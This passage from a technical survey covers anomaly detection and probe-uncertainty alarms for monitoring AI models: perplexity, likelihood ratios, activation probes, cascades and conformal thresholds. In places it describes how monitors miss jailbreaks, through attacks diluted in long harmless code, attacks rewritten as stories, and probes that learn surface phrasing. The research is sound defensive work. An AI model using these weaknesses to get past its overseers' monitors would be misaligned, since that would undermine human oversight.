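Learning the larger structure of photographs improved the full model's predictions by only 0.13 bits. The rest of its predictive ability came from local regularities, such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours, and these are also present in images of house numbers.

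Changing the distribution a model starts from can help. Glow, a normalizing flow, usually starts from a single bell curve and transforms it to fit the data. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that this works badly for data with separate clusters, because the transformation can't split one region into two and leaves an area of high density between the clusters. In their test with two clusters of points in a plane, a model built on one bell curve gave the trusted points an average log-likelihood of −3.25 and foreign points in the gap a slightly lower −4.87. With a bell curve for each cluster, the average for the foreign points fell to −40.11.

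The same change lowered the likelihood that models trained on clothing images assigned to handwritten digits. But it requires sorting the training data into clusters first, and Kamoi and Kobayashi used only small subsets of the image datasets because the full ones would have needed very many clusters.

### Flagging surprise that is too low

If foreign inputs can be too probable, an obvious repair is to flag unusual surprise in either direction. The typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues propose does this for a batch of inputs:

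1. Compute the model's average surprise on its training data.
2. Draw many random batches from trusted data held out of training, and record how far each batch's average surprise is from the training average.
3. Set the threshold at the distance that 99% of these batches stay within.
4. Flag a new batch if its average surprise is further away than that, whether above or below.

The table shows the share of foreign batches that the test flagged with Glow models. It flagged no more than 2% of normal batches.

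| Trusted images | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing | Letters (NotMNIST) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test solves the original problem, provided that unfamiliar inputs arrive together. This can happen when someone replaces a camera and every image changes at once. But a jailbreak usually arrives among ordinary prompts, and the test is weak even on batches of two.

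Larger batches don't always help, because foreign data can have the same average surprise as trusted data. In the ten-picture example, a source with 1 bit of entropy and 2 bits of divergence would average 3 bits, the same as the trusted source. Similarly, with a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the average surprise of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of new faces was, so any threshold that flagged the CIFAR images would also have flagged the new faces. With PixelCNN in place of Glow, the test flagged only 1% of the batches of letters at every batch size in the table. When the trusted images were CIFAR-10 and the foreign ones were CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things, the test with Glow flagged only about 20% of batches of 150.

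### Subtracting a second model's surprise

Another fix works on single inputs by measuring surprise relative to a second model that captures whatever makes an input easy or hard to predict in general.

Ren, Liu and colleagues came to this idea while working on classifiers that identify bacteria from DNA fragments (*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2019). Such classifiers will encounter species that were undiscovered when they were trained. The researchers fitted a generative model to fragments from ten known classes and found that its likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a fragment, a crude statistic that unrelated bacteria can share. In pictures of clothing, likelihood similarly had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of black background pixels.

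They therefore trained a background model on copies of the trusted data in which they had randomly replaced some letters or pixels, typically 10 to 20%. This destroys the distinctive patterns but keeps the crude statistics. The score is the log-likelihood under the original model minus that under the background model, and a low score marks an input as foreign. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

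| Trusted data | Foreign data | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria | Later discoveries | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The image results reversed completely, but the improvement on DNA, the realistic test, was modest. Detection on DNA was worse for bacteria genetically closer to the known classes. Ren and colleagues also used other foreign data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, to help choose the amount of random replacement, though they report that simulated foreign data can be used instead.

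Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain why ratios work. Both models' average surprise includes the entropy of the new data, so subtracting one average from the other cancels the entropy and leaves the difference between the models' divergences from the data's source. In the ten-picture example, suppose the second model diverges from the foreign source by 0.2 bits and from the trusted source by 0.7 bits. The foreign data then have an average surprise of 2 bits under the first model and 1.2 under the second, a difference of 0.8. For the trusted data the difference is 3 − 3.7 = −0.7, so the foreign data now score higher than the trusted data.

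Cancelling the entropy isn't enough, because the result also depends on how well the second model describes the foreign data. A second model that gave every input the same probability would cancel the entropy just as exactly, but it would only subtract a constant and leave the ranking of inputs as wrong as before.

Serrà and colleagues use compression software instead of training a second model. Their score is the surprise in bits minus the compressed size in bits, both divided by the number of values in the image. A flat-coloured image has little surprise but compresses to almost nothing, so its score is high. Zero is a natural threshold, because above it the general-purpose software describes the image in fewer bits than the specialized model does. The AUROCs below are for two models trained on CIFAR-10.

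| Foreign images | Glow, surprise | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, surprise | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

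The correction works very well on images that are simpler than photographs and poorly on other photographs. These AUROCs compare each set of images with the model's own training images, and with Glow even new CIFAR-10 images score 0.618 (last row). Some of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 must therefore come from the model having seen the training images. With PixelCNN++, CIFAR-100 is barely distinguishable from CIFAR-10, and the correction makes detection of TinyImageNet worse.

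Zhang and colleagues propose their local model as the one to subtract, because it describes what natural images have in common. In their figures, the full model's advantage over the local one was 0.13 bits on CIFAR-10, 0.02 on faces and zero on house numbers. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small next to a total surprise of more than 3 bits.

### Changes of style and changes of meaning in text

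Other photographs are hard to detect as unfamiliar because their novelty is in their subject, which accounts for little of their surprise. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found the same division in text. They distinguish background shifts, in which the style or domain changes but the clues to the right label stay much the same, from semantic shifts, in which those clues change, for example because a new category appears.

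They compared two ways of detecting unfamiliar text on 14 pairs of datasets. The first used the text's perplexity under a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the trusted text, and the second used the confidence (highest class probability) of a classifier trained on the same trusted text. Perplexity worked better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and confidence worked better on both semantic shifts. The table gives AUROCs for some of the pairs and, where the labels still apply, the change in the classifier's accuracy in percentage points. SNLI, MNLI and RTE are collections of sentence pairs for natural language inference.

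| Trusted text | New text | Perplexity | Confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | – |
| Four classes of Wikipedia text | Ten other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 | – |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
| MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 |

The split arises because the two signals measure different things. Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens reflect the style and setting of a text. A classifier learns only what separates its labels, so it can recognize praise without responding to a change from films to restaurants. Two pairs are weak evidence for the claim about semantic shift, although Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation where they controlled both kinds of shift.

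For a safety monitor, the accuracy column matters more than which method won. Perplexity separated business reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, yet the classifier was slightly more accurate on the business reviews than on its usual text. Perplexity separated RTE from SNLI a little less well, and the classifier's accuracy collapsed on RTE. The size of the perplexity signal did not indicate which change was harmful. On the news stories, the classifier was bound to mislabel every story on a new topic, and perplexity detected those stories little better than chance.

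Both alarms generally failed on datasets designed to expose classifiers' weaknesses. Perplexity was slightly more robust, but it was unreliable on repetitive text. Once a phrase has appeared, a language model can easily predict further copies, so repetition lowers the average surprise, much as flat colour does in an image.

### Generative models of activations

A surprise alarm could also monitor a language model's activations, given a good enough generative model of them. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained the most ambitious such model so far, using a billion activations from the residual stream of a Llama model. It is a diffusion model, the type used in many image generators. Training mixes random noise into an activation and trains a network to predict the direction from the activation to the noise. Unlike PCA or a sparse autoencoder,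 it doesn't assume that activations are sums of a few directions.

The diffusion model fits the activations well. Replacing Llama 8B's activations with versions that the diffusion model had partly noised and then restored raised the language model's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The diffusion model also improved steering, in which researchers push an activation along a chosen direction to change the language model's behaviour. Strong pushes garble the text, and pulling the activation back towards natural ones with the diffusion model made the text more fluent for the same effect on behaviour.

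Luo and colleagues suggest, only as a future direction, that a high prediction error might flag unusual activations. Their steering results are mildly encouraging, since the diffusion model can evidently correct activations that someone has pushed out of their natural range. But a jailbreak works through the prompt, so the network produces the resulting activations itself. These might have low prediction error under a diffusion model trained on a billion varied examples from the web. The diffusion model also treats each token's activation separately, so it would miss an unusual sequence of ordinary activations.

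Its prediction error may also be subject to the likelihood paradox, because some activations may be easy to restore whether or not they are familiar. The density score from Johnston and colleagues' normalizing flow did little better than chance, which is a mild warning, though they had not fitted the flow to trusted data.

### Surprise in systems that act

For a robot or a game-playing agent, a monitor can also measure surprise by predicting the result of each action and comparing the prediction with what happens. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared this approach with seven others on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a trained agent lands a spacecraft by firing its engines. They fitted each detector to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps. They then introduced nine kinds of fault, one at a time, a third of the way through a run, with 20 test runs for each kind.

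The prediction-error detector, PEDM, uses several neural networks, each of which predicts a range of possible next states for the spacecraft from its current state and the chosen action. The score is the squared distance from the true next state to the nearest prediction. A kernel density detector measures surprise in the older sense, by how rare the observed data are among normal runs. These are their AUROCs, averaged over the nine faults, alongside those of two other detectors.

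| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prediction error (PEDM) | 0.874 |
| Statistics of recent steps | 0.839 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.649 |

The two kinds of surprise were best at detecting different faults. Kernel density was the best detector when the readings jumped to a new range (AUROC 0.997) and when an engine control stuck (0.919), because both put the spacecraft in states it rarely visits. PEDM was best when the spacecraft began to move further than it should at each step (0.927) and when this fault developed gradually (0.869). Smaller versions of the fault were much harder to detect, and PEDM scored only 0.608 at the mildest setting.

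Delayed sensor readings were difficult for every detector. Each delayed reading is an ordinary state, so density can't reveal the fault, and PEDM scored only 0.697. Its worst result, 0.636, was for a fault that altered the motion only when the main engine fired. That score is low partly because the test counts every step after the fault begins as abnormal, including steps when the engine was off and the fault had no effect.

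Mittag and colleagues found that PEDM's scores also tended to be higher late in a run even when nothing was wrong, so comparing steps before and after a fault made it look better than it was. When they instead compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal run, PEDM's mean AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.874. Another detector, based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge, fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so its original AUROC had mostly reflected how late in the run each step came.

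Even after the correction, PEDM was slow to raise an alarm despite its high AUROC. Its alarm threshold was the highest score on normal runs held out to set it, and most faulty steps scored below that. After a fault began, 334 steps remained, and PEDM took an average of 272 of them to raise an alarm. It never raised one for the main-engine fault.

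## Using a probe's uncertainty as the alarm

The reference models discussed so far describe normal data as a whole, while a probe learns one concept from labelled examples, such as whether a request is harmful. If the current activation is unlike any of those examples, the probe still produces an output, but the examples provide little evidence for it. An alarm could catch such cases by measuring how uncertain the output remains given the labelled examples.

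### Why the probability is not enough

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation. Given an activation a, it computes a logit z and converts it into a probability p:

z = w·a + b and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training chooses the weights w and the offset b so that p is high on examples with the concept and low on the others. A logit of zero gives p = 50%, and the activations with that logit form a flat boundary between the two classes. The obvious alarm would flag any case where p is close to 50%.

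An alarm based on the probe's uncertainty flags activations near the decision boundary, which may be familiar, and misses unfamiliar ones far from it. Suppose the probe's bias b is zero and an activation has a logit of 2, which gives a probability of 88%. An activation three times as long in the same direction has a logit of 6 and a probability of 99.8%. The apparent chance of error drops from 12% to 0.2% without any new evidence. The alarm also misses changes at right angles to the probe's weight vector w, because they don't change the logit. The same can happen in an image classifier.

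Deeper classifiers have the same fault. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the class logits keep growing. For almost any starting input, confidence in some class therefore approaches 100%. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't prevent this. The theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum. A probe's inputs are activations, which have no built-in maximum, although the model may never produce extremely large ones on real inputs.

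One remedy is to add an extra class, similar to ViM's invented "none of the above" class, that outweighs the original ones far from the training data, as *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) does. A simpler remedy is to divide each activation by its length before passing it to the probe, but this doesn't address changes in direction. David, Fomin and LeVi found in *Latent Undertow* (2026) that even a typo turns the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees while barely changing its length.

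### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability of 50% can mean that the probe has seen too few relevant examples, or that the label is ambiguous. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. More labelled examples reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with olives. Only about 60% of people say an olive is a fruit. They know olives well, but the category is fuzzy. Suppose someone shows you an olive in a martini glass, tells you it is a "blicket", and asks whether an olive on a tree is also a blicket. You might again say 60%, but because you have seen only one blicket and the word might apply only to cocktails.

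A safety monitor needs to distinguish borderline requests from unfamiliar ones because they call for different responses. A question about picking locks may be familiar but borderline, so the operator has to set a policy for it. When a request is unfamiliar, someone needs to examine it and perhaps label more examples like it.

The uncertainty in a language model's next-token predictions has the same two parts, much as average surprise divides into entropy and divergence. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. For a calibrated model, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) equates the epistemic part with the information in the context that the model doesn't use.

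### Gaussian process probes

An ordinary linear probe has a single set of weights. A Gaussian process probe keeps a probability distribution over many possible classifiers, which narrows as labelled examples come in. It works like this:

1. Choose a prior for g, the probability that the concept applies to a given activation. The prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(ε, ε), which spreads belief over the values of g from 0 to 1. With ε = 1 every value is equally likely. With ε = 0.1 most of the belief lies near 0 and 1, so the probe starts by assuming that the concept is clear-cut.
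2. Choose a kernel, a formula for how much a label on one activation should affect beliefs about another. Wang, Ku and colleagues append a 1 to each activation and use the cosine of the angle between the results, multiplied by a constant.
3. Update on the labelled activations. A positive label changes the distribution at that activation from Beta(ε, ε) to Beta(ε + s, ε), and a negative label changes it to Beta(ε, ε + s). The number s sets how much weight each label carries.
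4. For a new activation, compute the distribution of g that results from all the labels.

The average of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both. With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, the values in the paper's main tests, one positive label moves the average at that activation from 50% to 5.1/5.2, or 98%. An activation whose kernel value with the labelled one is zero keeps the prior. Gaussian processes spread each label's effect to activations between these two cases. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. The method uses one for each Beta parameter and takes the difference between them as the logit of g, so the update has an exact formula.

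The cosine kernel also removes most of the problem with activation length. Tripling an activation of length 10 turns the extended vector by only about 4 degrees, so the probe's prediction and uncertainty hardly change. The drawback is that uncertainty also stays low for an enormous activation in a familiar direction.

The probe reports two measures of uncertainty alongside the average of g, which Wang, Ku and colleagues call the judged probability:

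episteme = −H[g] and alea = E[−g ln g − (1 − g) ln(1 − g)].

Episteme is the negative entropy of the distribution of g, so it is high when the probe estimates the probability precisely, even if the estimate is 50%. Alea is the average ambiguity of the label and can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. These are the results for the olives.

| Is an olive a … | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
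| fruit? | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| blicket? | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

An alarm based only on the probability would flag "fruit" and pass "blicket", although "blicket" is the concept the probe has little evidence about. Episteme ranks the two correctly.

The 91% is still awkward because Wang, Ku and colleagues themselves call it irrational to give probabilities close to 0 or 1 on little evidence, and the probe comes close to doing so. In another of their examples, the judged probability for a new rabbit was 96% after a single photograph of a rabbit, and it fell to 60% after one photograph of a dog with a negative label was added. A prior that favors clear-cut concepts lets a few examples have a large effect. The low alea for "blicket" also reflects this prior more than anything the probe has learned about blickets.

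Wang, Ku and colleagues tested the probe as a detector of unfamiliar images, using the variance of the logit in place of episteme because it is faster to compute. They compared it with the highest class probability of a linear probe, the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest labelled examples, and an ensemble of 100 linear probes. The tests covered computer-generated shapes and ten tasks built from ImageNet photographs. The Gaussian process probe was on a par with the best method on each task, though it was not always the best itself. The Mahalanobis distance did worse, possibly because it needs more examples than the activation has dimensions.

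However, every test used random noise as its unfamiliar images. Noise is about as different from a photograph as an image can be, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would handle new kinds of photograph, and even weaker evidence for new kinds of harmful request. The method also depends on the network's activations. When a network maps dogs and cats to the same place in activation space, as in Li and colleagues' demonstration, a Gaussian process probe trained on many cats will have low uncertainty about dogs.

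### Disagreement among probes

A simpler way to get a distribution over classifiers is to train several and compare their answers. If M probes give probabilities p₁ to p_M with average p̄, and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, then

H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + disagreement.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right estimates the aleatoric part, and the rest, which is the disagreement between the probes, estimates the epistemic part. If two probes both answer 50%, the disagreement is zero. If one answers 1% and the other 99%, the average is still 50%, but nearly all the uncertainty is disagreement.

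In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) applied this formula to bird photographs. Their models detect 112 attributes, such as leg colour, and then use a linear classifier to choose among 200 species. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, five detectors gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 that the bird had grey legs. The average probability is 0.52, which has an entropy of 0.69. Subtracting the average of the five separate entropies, 0.22, leaves 0.47 for disagreement. The model then misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird.

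Over the whole test set, disagreement about the species correlated with correctness at −0.46 to −0.48, depending on the training method. Mistakes were therefore more common when the detectors disagreed more, but with a correlation this size, they could still have agreed on many mistakes. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so the result applies to difficult birds rather than unfamiliar inputs. The five detectors were also complete image networks, which can differ from one another far more than linear probes can.

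Retraining a linear probe from a new random start produces almost the same probe. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez point out that linear classifiers with the same inputs converge on the same solution, so the probes in an ensemble have to differ in their training data or in the inputs each one receives. Wang, Ku and colleagues trained each of their 100 linear probes on a random resample of the labelled examples. When they set the true probability of a label to 50%, the ensemble gave extreme predictions once it had eight or more examples. It also had higher episteme with two examples than with more. They describe the ensemble as "confidently ignorant". Resamples of two examples contain the same few facts, so the probes can agree even when they have learned little.

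Linear ensembles have the same problem with length. If two probes give an activation logits of 2 and 3, their probabilities are 88% and 95%. At three times the length, where neither probe has any data, the logits are 6 and 9, and the probes disagree by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

The choice of disagreement measure also matters. One measure compares only each ensemble member's most likely answer. *probly* (2026), which presents software for measuring uncertainty, found that this measure barely separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs. It was exactly zero on most inputs of both kinds because the members usually agreed on the top answer.

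No way of combining probes can recover information that all of them lack. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that an ensemble can detect and a part that it can't. If no probe's training data included a new kind of attack, all of the probes may classify it as harmless for the same reason. Consistent with this, ensembles helped little on unfamiliar subjects in *From Signals to Transfer* (2026). A single probe that estimated whether claims in generated text were reliable had an AUROC of 0.71 on familiar biographies but averaged only 0.60 on unfamiliar material, such as texts about artworks and cities, where four ensembles averaged between 0.61 and 0.63.

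### Passing uncertain cases to a larger monitor

A probe's uncertainty is most useful when there is a better monitor to consult. Running a probe takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations, whereas having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost. A cascade runs the probe on every conversation and sends only some of them to the larger monitor.

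In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a cascade to find conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations for about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on six other datasets. The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.916. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried. The probe would be a poor monitor on its own, so it matters a great deal which cases the cascade sends on to its next stage.

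The researchers compared sending the larger monitor the conversations with the probe's highest scores, its lowest scores, or scores nearest the median. They also compared averaging the two monitors' scores, taking the maximum, and keeping only the larger monitor's score. Sending the middle cases and averaging the scores worked best most consistently. They centred the band on the median rather than on 50% because the probes tended to underestimate the stakes. When the cascade consulted one fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters on only 40% of the conversations, it did at least as well as that model did on all of them. Even some monitors that were weaker than the probe improved the result, which suggests that they made different mistakes from the probe.

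Yet McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend sending the middle cases to the larger monitor in a deployed system. In practice, "high-stakes" would be a first filter for some more specific problem, so the cases with high scores would be the ones to examine further. The test results may also not carry over to deployment, because half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, which put the median score near the boundary between the classes. If only 1% of real conversations are high-stakes and the probe ranks all of them at the top, the middle 10% sent to the larger monitor would contain none of them.

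Fixed thresholds avoid this. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. It accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. They chose the thresholds on separate data to minimize a weighted error in which flagging ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missing an attack.

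Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Beyond the best point, sending more cases raised the error again. The probe evidently handled some of the cases at the extremes better than the larger model, so checking more cases with a larger model isn't always safer.

### Confident mistakes

A cascade can correct a probe's mistake only if the probe's score sends the case to the larger monitor. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts made up mostly of harmless code. Averaging diluted the attack, just as ordinary text dilutes a suffix in a whole-prompt perplexity filter. A cascade would find this failure hard to correct, because a band wide enough to send these attacks to the larger monitor would probably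 include most long, harmless prompts too. Kramár and colleagues prefer a probe that takes the highest score over short windows, and it missed only 3.0% of the attacks.

Short prompts can cause equally complete failures. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using each prompt's last activation. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. The table shows the percentage of prompts the classifiers got right. Dolly is another collection of harmless prompts, and HarmBench, like AdvBench, contains harmful ones.

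| Model | Harmful training prompts | Familiar prompts | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |

A classifier that guessed at random would get about half of the harmful prompts right. A score of zero means this one had learned a rule that labeled them all harmless. One likely rule is that questions are harmful and instructions are harmless, since HarmBench and AdvBench, like Alpaca, mostly contain instructions.

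Further tests support this reading. Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Classifiers that were almost perfect on the originals labeled only 8 to 37% of the new versions as harmless. When the researchers also changed the sentence structure, accuracy on the two datasets they retested rose to between 83 and 100%. The classifiers also raised false alarms on 40 to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

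Accuracy doesn't measure how far these prompts were from the boundary, so an uncertainty band might have caught some of them. But nothing in the training data would have put them near the boundary. More varied training helps, but not with every kind of prompt. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks but 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories.

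Probes that estimate whether a model's own answer is correct have performed better. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared such a probe with the confidence that a forecasting model stated in words. Both ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence. The probe remained better calibrated on two unfamiliar sources of questions. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes carried over reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, especially in mathematics, but not consistently to other domains. Neither paper tested questions written to fool the probe.

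### Warning of robot failures

A robot can make the same mistake consistently. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. Covering part of each image with a black rectangle cut the model's success rate on five simulated tasks from 57% to 17%.

The study compared a linear probe on the model's activations, trained to recognize the steps shortly before a failure, with action disagreement, which needs no labelled failures. Action disagreement is measured by making several small random changes to the current image and checking how much the resulting actions vary. The table gives AUROCs for identifying the last 15 steps before a failure in failed runs.

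| Warning | Black rectangle | Shifted camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, layer 8 | 0.952 | – |
| Probe, layer 10 | 0.801 | – |
| Probe, layer 16 | 0.972 | 0.689 |
| Action disagreement | 0.496 | – |

Action disagreement did no better than guessing. A robot that has mistaken one object for another may reach for the wrong object the same way in every version of the image, so its actions agree until it fails.

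The probe's score of 0.972 overstates how well it would predict new failures. Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on the same tasks with the same starting positions, so it may have recognized familiar scenes or how far a task had progressed. They call the result retrospective for this reason. When they tested the probe on shifted images without retraining it, its score fell to 0.689. That score is a better guide to how it would perform under a new disturbance, although those runs also reused the starting positions.

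The probe also raised too many alarms. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on unaltered images, it issued an average of 3.32 warnings per run when the camera was undisturbed. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed runs. But an operator who had to stop the robot about three times per run would soon switch the monitor off.

### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

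A probe can also be uncertain when nothing important is at stake. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested probes that estimate how likely a language model is to be right when it grades other models' answers. The probes were usually better calibrated than the judges' own stated confidence. For several models, though, the probes were too cautious and so did worse on RewardBench, an easier test on which the judges were highly accurate. A cascade built on those probes would trigger many second opinions and find few mistakes.

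Gaussian process probes have a related weakness. Their kernel treats every direction in the activation alike, so a new language or format can lower episteme as much as a new kind of harmful request. The probe's labels mark which examples are harmful, but the kernel doesn't use them to determine which differences between examples matter.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez test whether doubt about a particular attribute affects the decision. They fix that attribute at the ensemble's average for every detector and measure how much the disagreement about the species falls. Fixing the ani's leg colour lowered it by 0.18, among the largest effects of any single attribute, so the doubt about leg colour did affect the decision. If the disagreement had not changed, that doubt would have been harmless however strongly the detectors differed about leg colour. The test works because their model makes every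 decision through named attributes. A probe that reads harmfulness directly from an activation has no such step, so its operator would need other experiments to find out what the uncertainty is about.

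## Setting the threshold and checking what the alarm responds to

A perplexity, a sparse autoencoder's error and a probe's uncertainty are only numbers until someone decides which values should raise an alarm. The same procedure works for all of them:

1. Freeze everything that affects the score, including the reference model and the software that runs the network.
2. Score normal cases that played no part in fitting the reference model, preferably cases from real use.
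3. Decide what share of normal cases the alarm may flag, and set the threshold at the score that only this share exceeds.
4. Measure recall at that threshold on known harmful cases, separately for each kind of harm.
5. Multiply the two rates by the numbers of normal and harmful cases expected in use.

### Counting the false alarms

The fifth step matters because harmful cases are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its alarm catches 90% of the harmful ones.

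| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The last column is πR / (πR + (1 − π)F), where π is the share of requests that are harmful, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add ten true alarms, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones.

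The table is optimistic because it keeps recall at 90% as the threshold rises. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internals, using four chat models and twelve families of jailbreak. One detector, MTK, had an average AUROC of 0.962 on Llama 3, but it caught an average of 17.4% of the attacks when its threshold was set to flag 1% of normal prompts. In the example, that would mean 17 true alarms among 10,000 false ones. The best average any of the four detectors achieved at that setting was 41.6%.

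### What conformal calibration guarantees

A threshold taken from a sample of normal cases may flag more of the next ones than its builder intended. Conformal calibration is a way of setting the threshold that limits this error without assuming anything about the shape of the scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (the 2021 tutorial) explains how to use it for outliers. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to language models that screen email. If a builder has scores s₁ to s_n from n normal cases, a new case with score s gets the p-value

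p = (1 + the number of sᵢ that are at least s) / (n + 1),

and the alarm flags the case if p is no larger than the chosen rate α.

With 999 normal cases and α = 1%, the alarm flags a new case if at most nine of the 999 score as high or higher. If the new case is also normal and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The alarm flags it only if it lands in the top ten, which has a 1% chance of happening, though the chance of a flag can be lower if scores tie.

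The guarantee covers only false alarms. It would hold even for random scores, which would catch only 1% of harmful cases at a 1% false alarm rate. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean a 99% chance of harm, because the chance of harm depends on how common harm is.

Low false-alarm rates require a lot of data. With n normal cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an alarm with α = 0.01% cannot fire unless the builder has at least 9,999 normal cases.

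The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. With 999 cases and no ties, the true rate for one particular set will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops a version whose guarantee holds for the particular calibration set the builder has.

Bista and colleagues compared conformal thresholds with the usual thresholds tuned on validation data, aiming to flag 1% of legitimate emails. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, the usual threshold flagged 4.0% and the conformal one 0.8%, while recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, and the next lower threshold would have flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails, above the target. Averaging three of its answers gave more distinct scores and raised recall to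 73.2%, with 0.5% of legitimate emails flagged. Having too few distinct scores could also limit other alarms based on a language model's stated confidence.

### When normal traffic changes

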